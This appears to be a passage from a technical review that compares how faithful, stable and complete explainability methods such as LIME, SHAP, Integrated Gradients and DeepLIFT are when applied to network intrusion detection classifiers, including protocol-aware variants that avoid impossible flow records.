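In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) used nine explainers across three tasks: finding anomalies in system logs, detecting malicious PDF files and recognising images altered to fool a classifier. They kept LIME, SHAP, Gradients and Integrated Gradients, and added Occlusion, DeepLIFT, two further gradient methods and DeepAID, which explains an anomaly by finding the closest normal input and showing where the two differ. They applied DeepAID to the system logs but left it out of their table of scores, which covers the other eight. They did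 not test LEMNA or LRP, although they describe DeepLIFT as equivalent to LRP. They did not measure completeness or running time. Instead of the overlap between repeated runs, they measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

Bhusal and colleagues mainly measure faithfulness by the correlation between a feature's attribution and the drop in predicted probability when the feature is modified. Integrated Gradients again came first, with 0.777, followed by Occlusion with 0.676 and DeepLIFT with 0.667. LIME, with 0.217, again scored higher than SHAP, with 0.171, while Gradients fell to last with 0.105. The broader claim that white-box explainers outperform black-box ones did not hold on this test, since Occlusion scored higher than both DeepLIFT and Gradients and can run without access to the network's internals. The scores are averages, and the paper does not state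 which of the three tasks they cover.

Integrated Gradients also came first on another measure, but that result should probably count against it. The test replaces the network's trained parameters with random ones and correlates the attributions before and after. Bhusal and colleagues treat a high correlation as good, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.994. But if an explanation stays the same after the network loses everything it learned, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Elsewhere in the paper, they list this insensitivity as a flaw of explanation methods. If a lower correlation is better, LIME has the best score, at 0.134.

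Bhusal and colleagues gave Occlusion their lowest overall rating despite its high faithfulness score. On the PDF task, it ranked features such as the document's creation date highly and left out the JavaScript counts and other known signs of malware. This ranking seems implausible, but if the network did rely on creation dates, Occlusion was right to report it. Integrated Gradients also left the JavaScript counts out of its top ten, which was mostly the positions of images and other elements in the file. The same method put those counts at the top for Warnecke and colleagues' PDF detector. The two networks were trained separately and may have learned to rely on different features, so neither list can be used to check the other.

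Bhusal and colleagues met the same difficulty when they interviewed security experts. A malware specialist with over ten years' experience said they would use only the methods that ranked the average image position first and discard the rest. A specialist in system logs was surprised that half of the methods gave the most weight to a routine event at the start of the sequence, and wanted to know how certain each ranking was before choosing between them. Both compared the explanations with their own knowledge of attacks, and neither could tell from the rankings which features the network had used.

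## SHAP against LIME on three intrusion detection datasets

In *E-XAI*, Arreche, Guntur, Roberts and Abdallah (2024) applied the six criteria, previously used for malware, to network traffic. They scored SHAP and LIME on seven classifiers and three intrusion detection datasets, and released their code as a baseline for other researchers. Arreche and Abdallah then tested Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT on the same datasets in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, and compared the results with the earlier ones. SHAP did better than LIME on most criteria. Arreche and Abdallah rank the white-box explainers slightly above both, but that ranking depends heavily on how they count, and some of their criteria do not measure what their names suggest.

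### The datasets and classifiers

| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 2,775,364 | 78 | 7 |
| NSL-KDD | 148,517 | 41 | 5 |
| RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | 31,433,875 | 29 | 3 |

RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 is the only one of the three datasets with real traffic. It comes from the Romanian Education Network and an EU-funded research project, and its format resembles NetFlow, Cisco's flow-monitoring protocol. Its three classes are normal traffic, denial of service and port scans. CIC-IDS-2017 has these classes plus botnets, brute-force password guessing, web attacks and infiltration.

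The seven classifiers in E-XAI are a random forest, two boosted ensembles (LightGBM and AdaBoost), a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and two neural networks. *XAI-IDS*, a framework from the same university, also applies seven classifiers to these three datasets, but it is meant to produce explanations, while E-XAI evaluates their quality. XAI-IDS scales each feature to a common range, trains on 70% of the records and uses SHAP to find the features that matter most for each classifier and each type of attack. Arreche's 2024 thesis, *Explainable AI Methods For Enhancing AI-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, covers both frameworks.

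### How the criteria changed

For descriptive accuracy, Warnecke and colleagues ranked the features separately for each input and measured the fall in that input's score. Arreche and Abdallah combine the explanations of many records into a single ranking for the whole dataset. They remove the top features from every record and measure the share of records that the classifier still labels correctly. They also train a new network each time. Their definition leaves the top features out of both training and testing, and they shrink the network's input layer to fit the remaining features. They state that their criteria are the same as in E-XAI, which suggests that the earlier study retrained its classifiers too.

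Whether the model is retrained after features are removed is a detail that is easy to lose when a criterion moves from one field to another. *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection*, which applies the six criteria to autonomous driving, defines descriptive accuracy as the loss of performance after systematic removal of the top features. This definition covers tests both with and without retraining, which can give opposite results.

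The single ranking can also hide a feature's influence. For Integrated Gradients and LRP, Arreche and Abdallah add up each feature's attributions over all the sampled records. A feature with an attribution of 0.6 on half of the records and −0.6 on the other half therefore gets a total of zero, the same as a feature the network never uses, although it affected every decision. The DeepLIFT ranking comes from the summary plot in the SHAP software, which by default averages the absolute values of the attributions. It may therefore differ from the other two rankings because of how the attributions were combined, not because of the explainer.

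Signs also matter for sparsity. Warnecke and colleagues measured how many attributions lie close to zero in either direction. Arreche and Abdallah rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then calculate the share of features at or below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{Sparsity}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : s_i \le \tau\}|}{d}$$

Here $s_i$ is the rescaled score of feature $i$ and $d$ is the number of features. If five features have total attributions of −4, 0, 0, 0 and 4, their rescaled scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The three irrelevant features look half as important as the top one, and a feature with a strong negative influence looks irrelevant. Taking absolute values first would prevent this, but the written procedure doesn't mention that step. *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* compares SHAP and LIME using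 the same kind of curve, which it summarises by the area underneath.

The stability test now has two versions. Both count the features that appear in the top $k$ of all three runs and divide by $k$. The local version explains the same record three times, as Warnecke and colleagues did. The global version compares rankings that each combine many records, and Arreche and Abdallah attribute its lower scores to chance differences between collections of records. *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* defines stability as how little an explanation changes because of the explainer's randomness, and robustness as how little it changes when the input changes slightly. Global stability fits neither definition, because even a deterministic explainer will produce a new ranking if it receives different records.

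Robustness has several meanings. Arreche and Abdallah test whether an attacker can separate an explanation from the decision. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes the reliability of explanations under attack from their stability under small changes that leave the prediction unchanged. An explainer can do well on one and badly on the other.

The definition of completeness changed the most. Warnecke and colleagues considered a black-box explainer incomplete if it returned empty explanations for some inputs. Arreche and Abdallah take the top-ranked feature of a record, move its value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and check after each step whether the classifier's decision changes. If it doesn't, they go on to the next feature. An explanation is valid if the class changes before they run out of features, and the completeness score is the percentage of records with a valid explanation.

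This test is closer to a removal test than to the original criterion, and its results depend on how many features the evaluator may change. Suppose a detector raises an alert when a connection shows at least six of ten warning signs, and one connection shows all ten. A faithful explanation gives the ten signs equal credit. If the evaluator changes two signs, eight remain, so the alert stands and the explanation counts as invalid, but if the evaluator changes five, the alert disappears and the same explanation counts as valid. Arreche and Abdallah had changed up to five features in E-XAI, but this time they changed at most two because their software ran out of memory.

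### SHAP's lead over LIME

Arreche and Abdallah compare their white-box results with most pairings of a classifier with SHAP or LIME. In many cases, their ranking also shows whether SHAP or LIME did better. In the table below, "not ranked" means that their comparison does not rank SHAP against LIME.

| Criterion | CIC-IDS-2017 | NSL-KDD | RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy (best pairing) | SHAP | SHAP | SHAP |
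| Sparsity (best pairing) | Not ranked | SHAP | SHAP |
| Global stability | LIME | Not ranked | Not ranked |
| Efficiency on one record | SHAP | SHAP | SHAP |
| Completeness | SHAP | SHAP | Not ranked |

On NSL-KDD, all three white-box explainers beat LIME in descriptive accuracy whichever classifier LIME was paired with, but they did not beat SHAP paired with the random forest or LightGBM. On CIC-IDS-2017, SHAP with the support vector machine ranked first among all pairings. On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, SHAP with either neural network tied for first with Integrated Gradients, while LIME's best pairing ranked lower. SHAP's lead in completeness is clearest on NSL-KDD, where it had or tied for the best result for every class and LIME came last.

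LIME's one advantage is its global stability on CIC-IDS-2017. The comparison implies that SHAP scored below 0.60 with the random forest and both neural networks, and that LIME scored above 0.65 with every classifier. The white-box explainers were generally more robust than SHAP and LIME, although LIME roughly matched them on NSL-KDD.

According to its caption, the white-box study's summary table shows SHAP outperforming LIME overall on the six criteria. Neither method appears in the table, so the caption is probably left over from E-XAI. It does match the pattern above. Although SHAP leads LIME, Arreche, Guntur and colleagues conclude in a poster about E-XAI that explainers still need to improve on the six criteria before anyone uses them in production.

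Most of SHAP's best results also come from particular classifiers. A removal test measures how far accuracy falls, which depends on the classifier as well as the explanation. Any reasonable ranking will score well on a support vector machine whose accuracy collapses after losing five features, but the same ranking will score poorly on a random forest with plenty of substitute features. SHAP's first place on CIC-IDS-2017 may therefore be due as much to the support vector machine as to SHAP.

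It is fairer to compare explainers on the same type of classifier, and the white-box explainers only work on neural networks. For the deep neural network, Integrated Gradients had better descriptive accuracy than SHAP on NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS-2017 and matched it on RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021. On sparsity, Integrated Gradients did better than SHAP on the first two datasets and worse on the third. However, the networks come from two separate studies, and their settings may differ.

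### The white-box explainers on the same data

The networks in the white-box study are small. Arreche and Abdallah used one hidden layer of seven nodes for CIC-IDS-2017, one of five nodes for NSL-KDD, and three of 128, 64 and 32 nodes for RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021. They left out softmax, the usual final step that turns a network's scores into probabilities, because the software for Integrated Gradients and LRP cannot handle it. They acknowledge that omitting it may have lowered accuracy.

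Descriptive accuracy fell most on RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, where removing features in the order given by Integrated Gradients or LRP reduced the network's accuracy from about 0.7 to about 0.3. With three classes, guessing would achieve roughly 0.3 if the classes were equally common. Accuracy also fell on NSL-KDD, most clearly for LRP. On CIC-IDS-2017, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.79 for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and it stayed level or rose for LRP.

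The stability scores were all 1.0 when the explainers ran three times on the same record, as expected from methods that use no random sampling. The global scores on CIC-IDS-2017 were 0.65 for LRP, 0.60 for DeepLIFT and 0.55 for Integrated Gradients. The researchers compared the top 20 features on this dataset, so these scores correspond to 13, 12 and 11 shared features. All three explainers scored 0.65 on NSL-KDD and 1.0 on RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, but the researchers compared only the top five features on the latter.

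The completeness results varied much more. On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, changing the two features that LRP ranked highest altered the predicted class of 96% of normal records, 99% of denial-of-service records and 100% of port scans. With DeepLIFT's top two, the figures were 0%, 24% and 0%. The order reversed for several attacks in CIC-IDS-2017, including port scans and infiltration, on which DeepLIFT scored 98% and LRP scored 0%. On NSL-KDD, no explainer scored above 46% on any class.

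Arreche and Abdallah say that white-box explainers are complete by nature, and they attribute the low scores to the limit of two features. If they are right, the scores do not measure completeness. The scores may show which explainer finds features that can change the decision on their own, but this test also lacks a random ranking for comparison, and almost any alteration could change the decision when a detector's output is close to its threshold.

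Results from other intrusion detectors do not settle how the explainers rank either. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) compared explanations of 2,000 alerts from a recurrent neural network. DeepLIFT beat SHAP on the paper's measure of faithfulness, and SHAP beat Integrated Gradients. Arreche and Abdallah had found Integrated Gradients better than DeepLIFT, and at least as good as SHAP on a deep neural network. The alert study reports extremely small p-values for its differences, so chance in the selection of alerts is unlikely to explain them, but the p-values do not show that the order would hold for another network, dataset or definition of faithfulness.

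### Removal with and without retraining

Retraining the classifier changes what a removal test measures. Suppose half the connections in a dataset are floods. Every flood has more than 1,000 packets and more than 60,000 bytes, and no normal connection exceeds either number. A detector learns to raise an alert when the packet count is above 1,000, and it ignores everything else. The destination port is only a weak clue, and a detector that used it alone would label 60% of the connections correctly.

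An evaluator can remove features by setting them to zero in the inputs of the trained detector, or by training a new detector without them. The two procedures give the following accuracies:

| Features removed | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Packet count | 50% | 100% |
| Byte count | 100% | 100% |
| Destination port | 100% | 100% |
| Packet count and byte count | 50% | 60% |
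| Packet count and destination port | 50% | 100% |

A faithful explanation ranks packet count first. Setting packet count to zero makes the original detector label every connection normal, so it misses all the floods and its accuracy drops to 50%. This drop counts in the explanation's favor. A detector retrained without packet count uses byte count instead and loses no accuracy. After retraining, the faithful explanation therefore scores no better than one that ranks destination port first, even though the original detector never used the port.

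In the rows with two removed features, the retrained detector loses accuracy only when packet count and byte count are both removed, so an explanation that ranks byte count second scores higher than one that ranks the port second. The original detector uses neither byte count nor the port. Retraining therefore favours explanations that list every feature with the same useful information, whether or not the detector relies on all of them. Conditional Shapley values would do well because they share credit among such features.

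Flow records contain many duplicate features. DeepLIFT's top ten for CIC-IDS-2017 includes both the standard deviation and the variance of packet length, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. A network without one can get the same information from the other. Arreche and Abdallah suggest relationships among the features as a reason accuracy did not fall for LRP on this dataset. They interpret the result as unusual behaviour by LRP, but with retraining, a faithful explanation could produce the same flat accuracy curve.

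Their published rankings suggest that chance differences between training runs are a second cause. Integrated Gradients and LRP have the same top ten features for CIC-IDS-2017, in the same order, so removing the first five or ten should have the same effect for both, apart from those chance differences. If the two curves separate later, the difference comes from features that few analysts would read. Yet one curve fell as expected and the other did not. The procedure requires only one accuracy value at each step, so a fall of six percentage points is hard to distinguish from the variation between trained networks.

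Duplic ​ate features may also help explain the steep fall on RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021. The top five features for both Integrated Gradients and LRP include the number of flows exported so far and the times of the first and last packet. All three can indicate when a connection took place, so the network may be able to use one in place of another. The first step of the test removes them together, which leaves the retrained network without a substitute. DeepLIFT ranks the number of exported flows tenth and puts neither timestamp in its top ten, so the first step of its test removes none of the three. Its weaker result could mean that it reported fewer duplicates, not that it described the network wrongly.

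A detector may need very few features. Corea, Liu and colleagues (2024) used occlusion on several types of classifier for the UNSW-NB15 dataset and found that most relied on fewer than three critical features. If the same held for the classifiers in E-XAI, which removes five features at a time, the first step would remove every feature a detector relied on. The test then could not show whether the explainer had ranked those features correctly.

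There is nonetheless a good argument for retraining, and it led to a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). Hooker and colleagues designed it for saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a classification. ROAR has four steps:

1. Explain every training and test input with the original classifier.
2. In each input, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked features with an uninformative value, such as the average.
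3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
4. Repeat the procedure with a random ranking, and credit the explainer only if its own ranking causes a greater loss.

The argument is that removing features without retraining gives the classifier inputs unlike any in its training data. For example, setting the packet count to zero turns a flood with 5,000 packets and 300,000 bytes into a record with 300,000 bytes and no packets. The classifier was never trained to score such a record, so accuracy may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because useful information was lost. Suppose a detector's score hardly changes between 1 and 10,000 packets but jumps at zero, because no training record had zero packets. The removal test would make the packet count look decisive, even though it has little influence on how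 the detector scores real traffic. A retrained classifier has learned from records with the same features missing, so these inputs are no longer unfamiliar.

ROAR can also mislead because it removes different features from different records, and the pattern of gaps can reveal the label. If an explainer ranks packet count first for floods and destination port first for normal traffic, the new classifier can recognise a flood by its missing packet count. Accuracy then stays high, so an explanation that identified the right features scores poorly. Arreche and Abdallah avoid this problem by removing the same columns from every record, but their version cannot test the explanation of an individual alert.

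Retraining is the right way to find out which features a new detector needs. Arreche, Guntur and Abdallah (2024), in *XAI-based Feature Selection for Improved Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, use explainers for this purpose. In a similar experiment, *XAI-IDS* compares SHAP's top-ranked features with those chosen by two earlier selection methods, and most classifiers performed better with SHAP's. This is evidence that SHAP finds informative features. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a feature can be informative even if the original detector doesn't use it.

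An analyst who asks why the installed detector raised an alert needs a test of that detector, which favors removing features without retraining. If the detector ignores a feature, changing that feature cannot affect the score, so the test never credits it. The size of any fall in the score is less trustworthy because it depends on the replacement value. Velmurugan and Ouyang (2024) note that researchers often adapt faithfulness tests for tabular data from work on images and text, and that the results often change with the test's parameters. Testing both with and without retraining is more informative than either test alone. A steep fall without retraining and none with it would suggest that the detector relies on a feature that other features in the data can replace.

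### Adding the criteria up

Arreche and Abdallah summarise their comparison with E-XAI in a table. For each dataset and criterion, white-box explainers, black-box explainers or both get a tick. They conclude that white-box explainers are slightly better overall and do worse only on stability, and advise using white-box explainers where possible.

Across the three datasets, white-box explainers have 13 ticks and black-box explainers have 11. The difference comes entirely from robustness, where white-box explainers have a tick for every dataset and black-box explainers have one only for NSL-KDD. Without that criterion, each group has 10. A security team that runs its explainer on a protected internal server might reasonably give robustness little weight, and for that team the white-box lead disappears. Another team might consider robustness indispensable, and the other 20 ticks would then hardly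 matter. Giving every tick equal weight is also a choice, and neither team has a reason to make it.

The ticks also don't show the size of a difference. LRP led by only one feature on global stability, but it got the same tick as it would have for a larger lead. Some ticks contradict the detailed results. DeepLIFT has one for completeness on RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, where it scored 0%, 24% and 0%, and LRP has one for descriptive accuracy on CIC-IDS-2017, where its curve did not fall. Arreche and Abdallah call LRP the best of the three white-box explainers overall, but they name Integrated Gradients as the best on CIC-IDS-2017, and DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients as the best on RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021.

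The six criteria are not independent evidence either. In these studies, descriptive accuracy and completeness both measure how the classifier's decisions change when the top-ranked features are altered, so an explainer that is good at finding influential features can score well twice for the same ability. Sparsity, stability and efficiency do not depend on whether the explanation is correct. A program that always assigned all importance to the destination port would rank first on all three without examining the classifier.

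A total score would be meaningful if its weights reflected a particular use, such as how much harm a late explanation does compared with a wrong one. None of the comparisons here sets its weights this way. Minimum requirements would suit most security teams better. A team would reject any explainer that fails a faithfulness test on its own detector, however fast it is, and consider speed only among those that pass. Arreche and Abdallah come close to this approach when they advise against using LRP, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT in production yet, since they base that advice on failings in individual criteria and not on the total, but they do not say what scores would be high enough.

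## Explainers that query impossible network traffic

To explain an alert on a UDP flow, LIME or KernelSHAP may have the classifier score a UDP flow with TCP flags set. Such a flow is impossible because UDP has no flags like TCP's SYN, which marks a request to open a connection. LIME's standard version for flow records draws each column separately, so it can combine UDP with TCP flags. KernelSHAP can do the same by keeping the alert's protocol and filling the flag columns from a TCP flow in its reference data. Either method can also produce a flow whose mean packet size is larger than its maximum packet size.

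The classifier returns a score for an impossible record just as it does for a real one. But it had no such records in training, so the score depends on how the classifier happens to extrapolate, and tests on real traffic can't show whether it is sensible. The score still goes into the explanation. Suppose KernelSHAP explains an alert using two features, the protocol and whether the flow contains a SYN flag, and its reference data consist of a single TCP flow that has the flag. It then needs four scores, which the table gives for two detectors:

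| Record | Possible? | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDP, no SYN (the alert) | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| TCP, SYN (the reference) | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TCP, no SYN | Yes, if recording began partway through a connection | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| UDP, SYN | No | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For Detector 1, the Shapley values are 0.7 for the protocol and 0.1 for the SYN flag. For Detector 2, they are 0.3 and 0.5. The two detectors give the same score to every flow a network could produce, yet the protocol ranks first for Detector 1 and the SYN flag ranks first for Detector 2.

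El-Mahmoud and colleagues call an explainer domain-blind when scores for impossible records can change its explanation. They propose writing down the rules that real flow records satisfy and restricting explainers to records that meet those rules.

### Rule-valid records

The rules fall into four families:

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Domain | Durations and packet counts are not negative, and the protocol columns indicate exactly one protocol |
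| Order | Maximum packet length ≥ mean ≥ minimum, and the standard deviation is no larger than the range |
| Protocol gate | TCP-only flags are zero in flows of any other protocol |
| Derived field | A stored packet-length range equals the maximum minus the minimum |

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rules and $\mathcal{X}$ the set of all rows that have the right columns. Each rule $r$ returns 1 for a record that obeys it and 0 otherwise. The rule-valid records are those that obey every rule:

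$$\mathcal{V}_{\mathcal{R}} = \bigcap_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \{x \in \mathcal{X} : r(x) = 1\}$$

El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove an invariance theorem about this set. Take two classifiers that return the same information for every rule-valid query. If an explainer makes only rule-valid queries when it runs on one of them, it gives the same explanation for both. The proof follows the explainer query by query:

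1. Run the explainer on both classifiers with the same record and the same random numbers. It has received no replies yet, so its first query is the same in both runs.
2. That query is rule-valid, so both classifiers return the same reply.
3. The two runs now have identical histories. Since the explainer chooses its next step from the history alone, it either makes the same query again in both runs or stops in both.
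4. The same reasoning applies to every later query. When the runs stop, the explainer computes both explanations from identical histories, so they are the same.

The proof requires the history to include every use of the classifier. If an explainer uses the classifier's scores to choose its reference record, for instance, those scores count as replies too. Conversely, if the reply to an impossible query can change the explanation, two classifiers that agree on all rule-valid records can receive different explanations, as Detectors 1 and 2 did.

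For explainers that use random numbers, the probability that the two explanations differ is at most the probability that a run includes a rule-breaking query. This limit probably helps little with standard LIME. If a dataset stores the maximum, minimum and range of packet lengths, and LIME draws all three separately from continuous distributions, the range will almost never equal the maximum minus the minimum. Nearly every run would then break a rule, and the limit would be close to 1. Many explanations could still be correct, because many of the rule-breaking records may get the same score as a valid neighbour. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often the standard explainers break the rules.

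White-box explainers can explain two classifiers differently even when both give every possible flow the same score. Suppose a detector adds to its score the amount by which the stored range differs from the maximum minus the minimum. This amount is zero for every possible flow, so adding it never changes a real score. But it does change the gradients, so Integrated Gradients could explain the detector differently with and without it, even along a path of possible flows. The theorem therefore also requires the two classifiers to have the same gradients for Integrated Gradients, and the same internal activations for DeepLIFT.

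The theorem extends to removal tests, which also submit altered records to the classifier. If the explainer and the test both make only rule-valid queries, two classifiers that return the same information on rule-valid records get the same test result. Common ways of removing a feature do not meet this condition. Setting the maximum packet length to zero but leaving the mean unchanged breaks an order rule. Replacing the SYN count of a UDP flow with the average over all traffic breaks a protocol gate. El-Mahmoud and colleagues replace features with averages in their faithfulness test and acknowledge that this can break the rules.

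### Changes to the four explainers

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built protocol-aware versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Two of these versions use a routine that repairs invalid records before the classifier scores them. The routine first handles values outside their permitted domain, then restores the order of the packet statistics, limits the standard deviation to the range, sets inactive flags to zero and recalculates the derived fields.

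For each copy of the alert, protocol-aware LIME draws a protocol from the training data. It then draws the other discrete features from training records with that protocol, adds random variation to the continuous features, and repairs the result. The remaining steps are the same as in standard LIME. The drawn protocol may differ from the alert's, so if most of the training traffic is TCP, the explanation of a UDP alert can depend largely on TCP flows.

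Protocol-aware KernelSHAP fills absent features from benign training records and then repairs the combined record. In the example with two detectors, repair makes the two explanations agree, but the attributions depend on how the record is repaired. The method removes the SYN flag from the impossible UDP flow, which restores the alert and its score of 0.9. Both detectors then get 0.7 for the protocol and 0.1 for the flag. Changing the protocol to TCP instead would produce an equally valid record with a score of 0.1, and both detectors would get 0.3 for the protocol and 0.5 for the flag.

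TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, use the benign reference records without any repair.

In this study, the standard version of Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a row of zeros to the alert, along which a flow can be 40% TCP. The protocol-aware version starts from a real training record whose score is close to the decision threshold. It first moves the continuous features to their values in the alert, then switches the discrete features one group at a time and credits each group with the resulting change in the score. The order of the switches can affect how much credit each group gets. This path can still break protocol rules if the starting record is UDP, the alert is TCP and the flag counts are continuous, because it then passes through UDP flows with growing numbers of TCP flags.

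Protocol-aware DeepLIFT uses the same kind of starting record as its reference and is otherwise unchanged.

### Repeatability

El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared the standard and protocol-aware versions on NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They applied SHAP and LIME to a neural network, a random forest and a boosted-tree classifier (XGBoost), but applied Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT only to the neural network.

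They measured repeatability, which the earlier studies call stability, by Jaccard overlap, the number of features two top-ranked lists share divided by the number of distinct features across the two. This gives lower figures than top-k overlap. For example, two top-ten lists with seven features in common have a top-k overlap of 0.7 and a Jaccard overlap of 7/13, or 0.54.

SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scored 1.0 in both versions. LIME's scores changed in every setting. In the table, the standard version comes first and the protocol-aware version second:

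| Dataset | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.23 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.62 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.60 |

El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise the six settings on UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where LIME's repeatability fell from 1.0 with the standard version to a mean of 0.575 with the protocol-aware one. They take this as evidence that repeatability depends on how LIME makes its copies. In the other six settings, however, it rose from a mean of 0.31 to 0.58. The protocol-aware version is therefore about equally repeatable on both pairs of datasets, but the standard version's repeatability differs widely between them, and this difference needs explaining.

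A method that makes random copies would not normally return the same top features every time for three classifiers on one dataset and then vary widely on another. This pattern could come from a few dominant features in UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, or from a fixed random seed, which makes LIME generate the same copies in every run. El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not report the seeds, the number of runs or the length of the lists, so readers cannot determine the cause. Neither the falls nor the rises show which explanation was right.

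### Faithfulness scores and rankings

The faithfulness test replaces the top-ranked features with their averages and measures how far the score for the true class falls. The result is the correlation between these falls and the size of the attributions, so a positive number means that features with larger attributions tended to matter more. The means over the four datasets were:

| Classifier | Explainer | Standard | Protocol-aware |
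|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Neural network | LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Random forest | SHAP | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | LIME | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 0.23 | 0.18 |

On the neural network, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT swap ranks, while SHAP remains first and LIME last. SHAP beats LIME on all three classifiers in both versions, so its lead over LIME is more consistent than the order of the white-box explainers, which also varied between the earlier comparisons.

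LIME's correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 settings, including all four with the neural network. Three of the five changes involve a value within 0.07 of zero, such as the change from −0.05 to 0.20 on NSL-KDD. The study gives no error margins, so these three could be due to chance. The change on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where the correlation for the neural network went from 0.49 to −0.30, is harder to attribute to chance.

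It is not clear that rule-breaking queries caused these changes, because protocol-aware LIME both changes the sampling and adds repair. Testing the new sampling without repair, and repair with the old sampling, would separate the two effects, but El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave such tests to future work. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT get a new starting record, so their attributions now describe how an alert differs from a borderline flow instead of a row of zeros. El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not specify which version of SHAP they ran on each classifier. TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP, which get no repair, would be expected to be perfectly repeatable, but so would KernelSHAP with a fixed seed.

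The test may also put protocol-aware LIME at a disadvantage. LIME fits its surrogate to repaired records, but the test uses records with averages filled in and no repair. A surrogate that describes the classifier well on possible flows could do badly on impossible ones. Repairing the test records too would show whether LIME's negative correlations persist.

Two further experiments suggest that the reference record matters more than repair. In one, El-Mahmoud and colleagues attacked the neural network with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every feature by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. A shift of a tenth of each feature's range made the network misclassify 63.7% of the records it had classified correctly. Repairing the attacked records reduced this to 51.5%, so part of the attack's success depended on impossible flows. The researchers then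 used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of attributions have the same proportions, to compare each record's attributions before the attack with those after attack and repair. Averaged over five sizes of shift, the similarity rose from −0.02 to 0.45 for DeepLIFT and from 0.21 to 0.41 for Integrated Gradients, both of which had a new reference record and no repair. It fell from 0.15 to 0.13 for LIME and from 0.22 to 0.12 for SHAP.

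In the other experiment, they used each ranking to discard features and trained new classifiers on the rest. Removing 90% of the features with protocol-aware DeepLIFT reduced weighted F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, by 0.94 percentage points. The standard version removed 85% and lost 2.25 points. Protocol-aware LIME removed 84% of the neural network's features but lost 4.27 points, the worst result of the 16 rankings and selection methods they compared.

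A rule-valid record may still describe traffic that no network ever carries. A two-packet flow totaling 40 megabytes satisfies every example rule in the paper, although an ordinary IP packet can't be larger than 64 kilobytes. El-Mahmoud and colleagues therefore define two additional standards. A record is support-consistent if it resembles a named sample of real traffic, and reconstructable if some valid sequence of packets would produce it. They did not test records against either standard, and they do not publish the exact rules for each dataset.

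### Shapley values on realistic data

Conditional Shapley values also avoid impossible records, because they replace absent features only with values that normally occur with the present ones. But unlike interventional Shapley values, which replace absent features independently of the present ones, they can assign importance to a feature the classifier never uses.

For example, CIC-IDS-2017 includes both the standard deviation and the variance of packet length. Suppose half the flows have a standard deviation of 10 and a variance of 100, and the other half have 200 and 40,000. A deviation detector uses only the standard deviation and gives a score of 0.9 to flows above 100 and 0.1 to the rest. A variance detector gives the same two scores using only the variance, with a threshold of 10,000, so the detectors agree on every flow. An explainer is then applied to an alert on a flow with values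 of 200 and 40,000.

With no features known, the average score is 0.5. For the deviation detector, knowing the standard deviation raises it to 0.9. The methods differ when only the variance is known. Independent replacement draws the standard deviation from all flows, so the average score stays at 0.5 and the variance gets no credit. The conditional method always fills in 200, because every flow with this variance has that standard deviation. This raises the average score to 0.9, so the variance gets half the credit.

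| Method | Deviation detector | Variance detector |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement | Deviation 0.4, variance 0 | Deviation 0, variance 0.4 |
| Conditional | Deviation 0.2, variance 0.2 | Deviation 0.2, variance 0.2 |
| Independent replacement, then repair of the variance | Deviation 0.4, variance 0 | Deviation 0.4, variance 0 |

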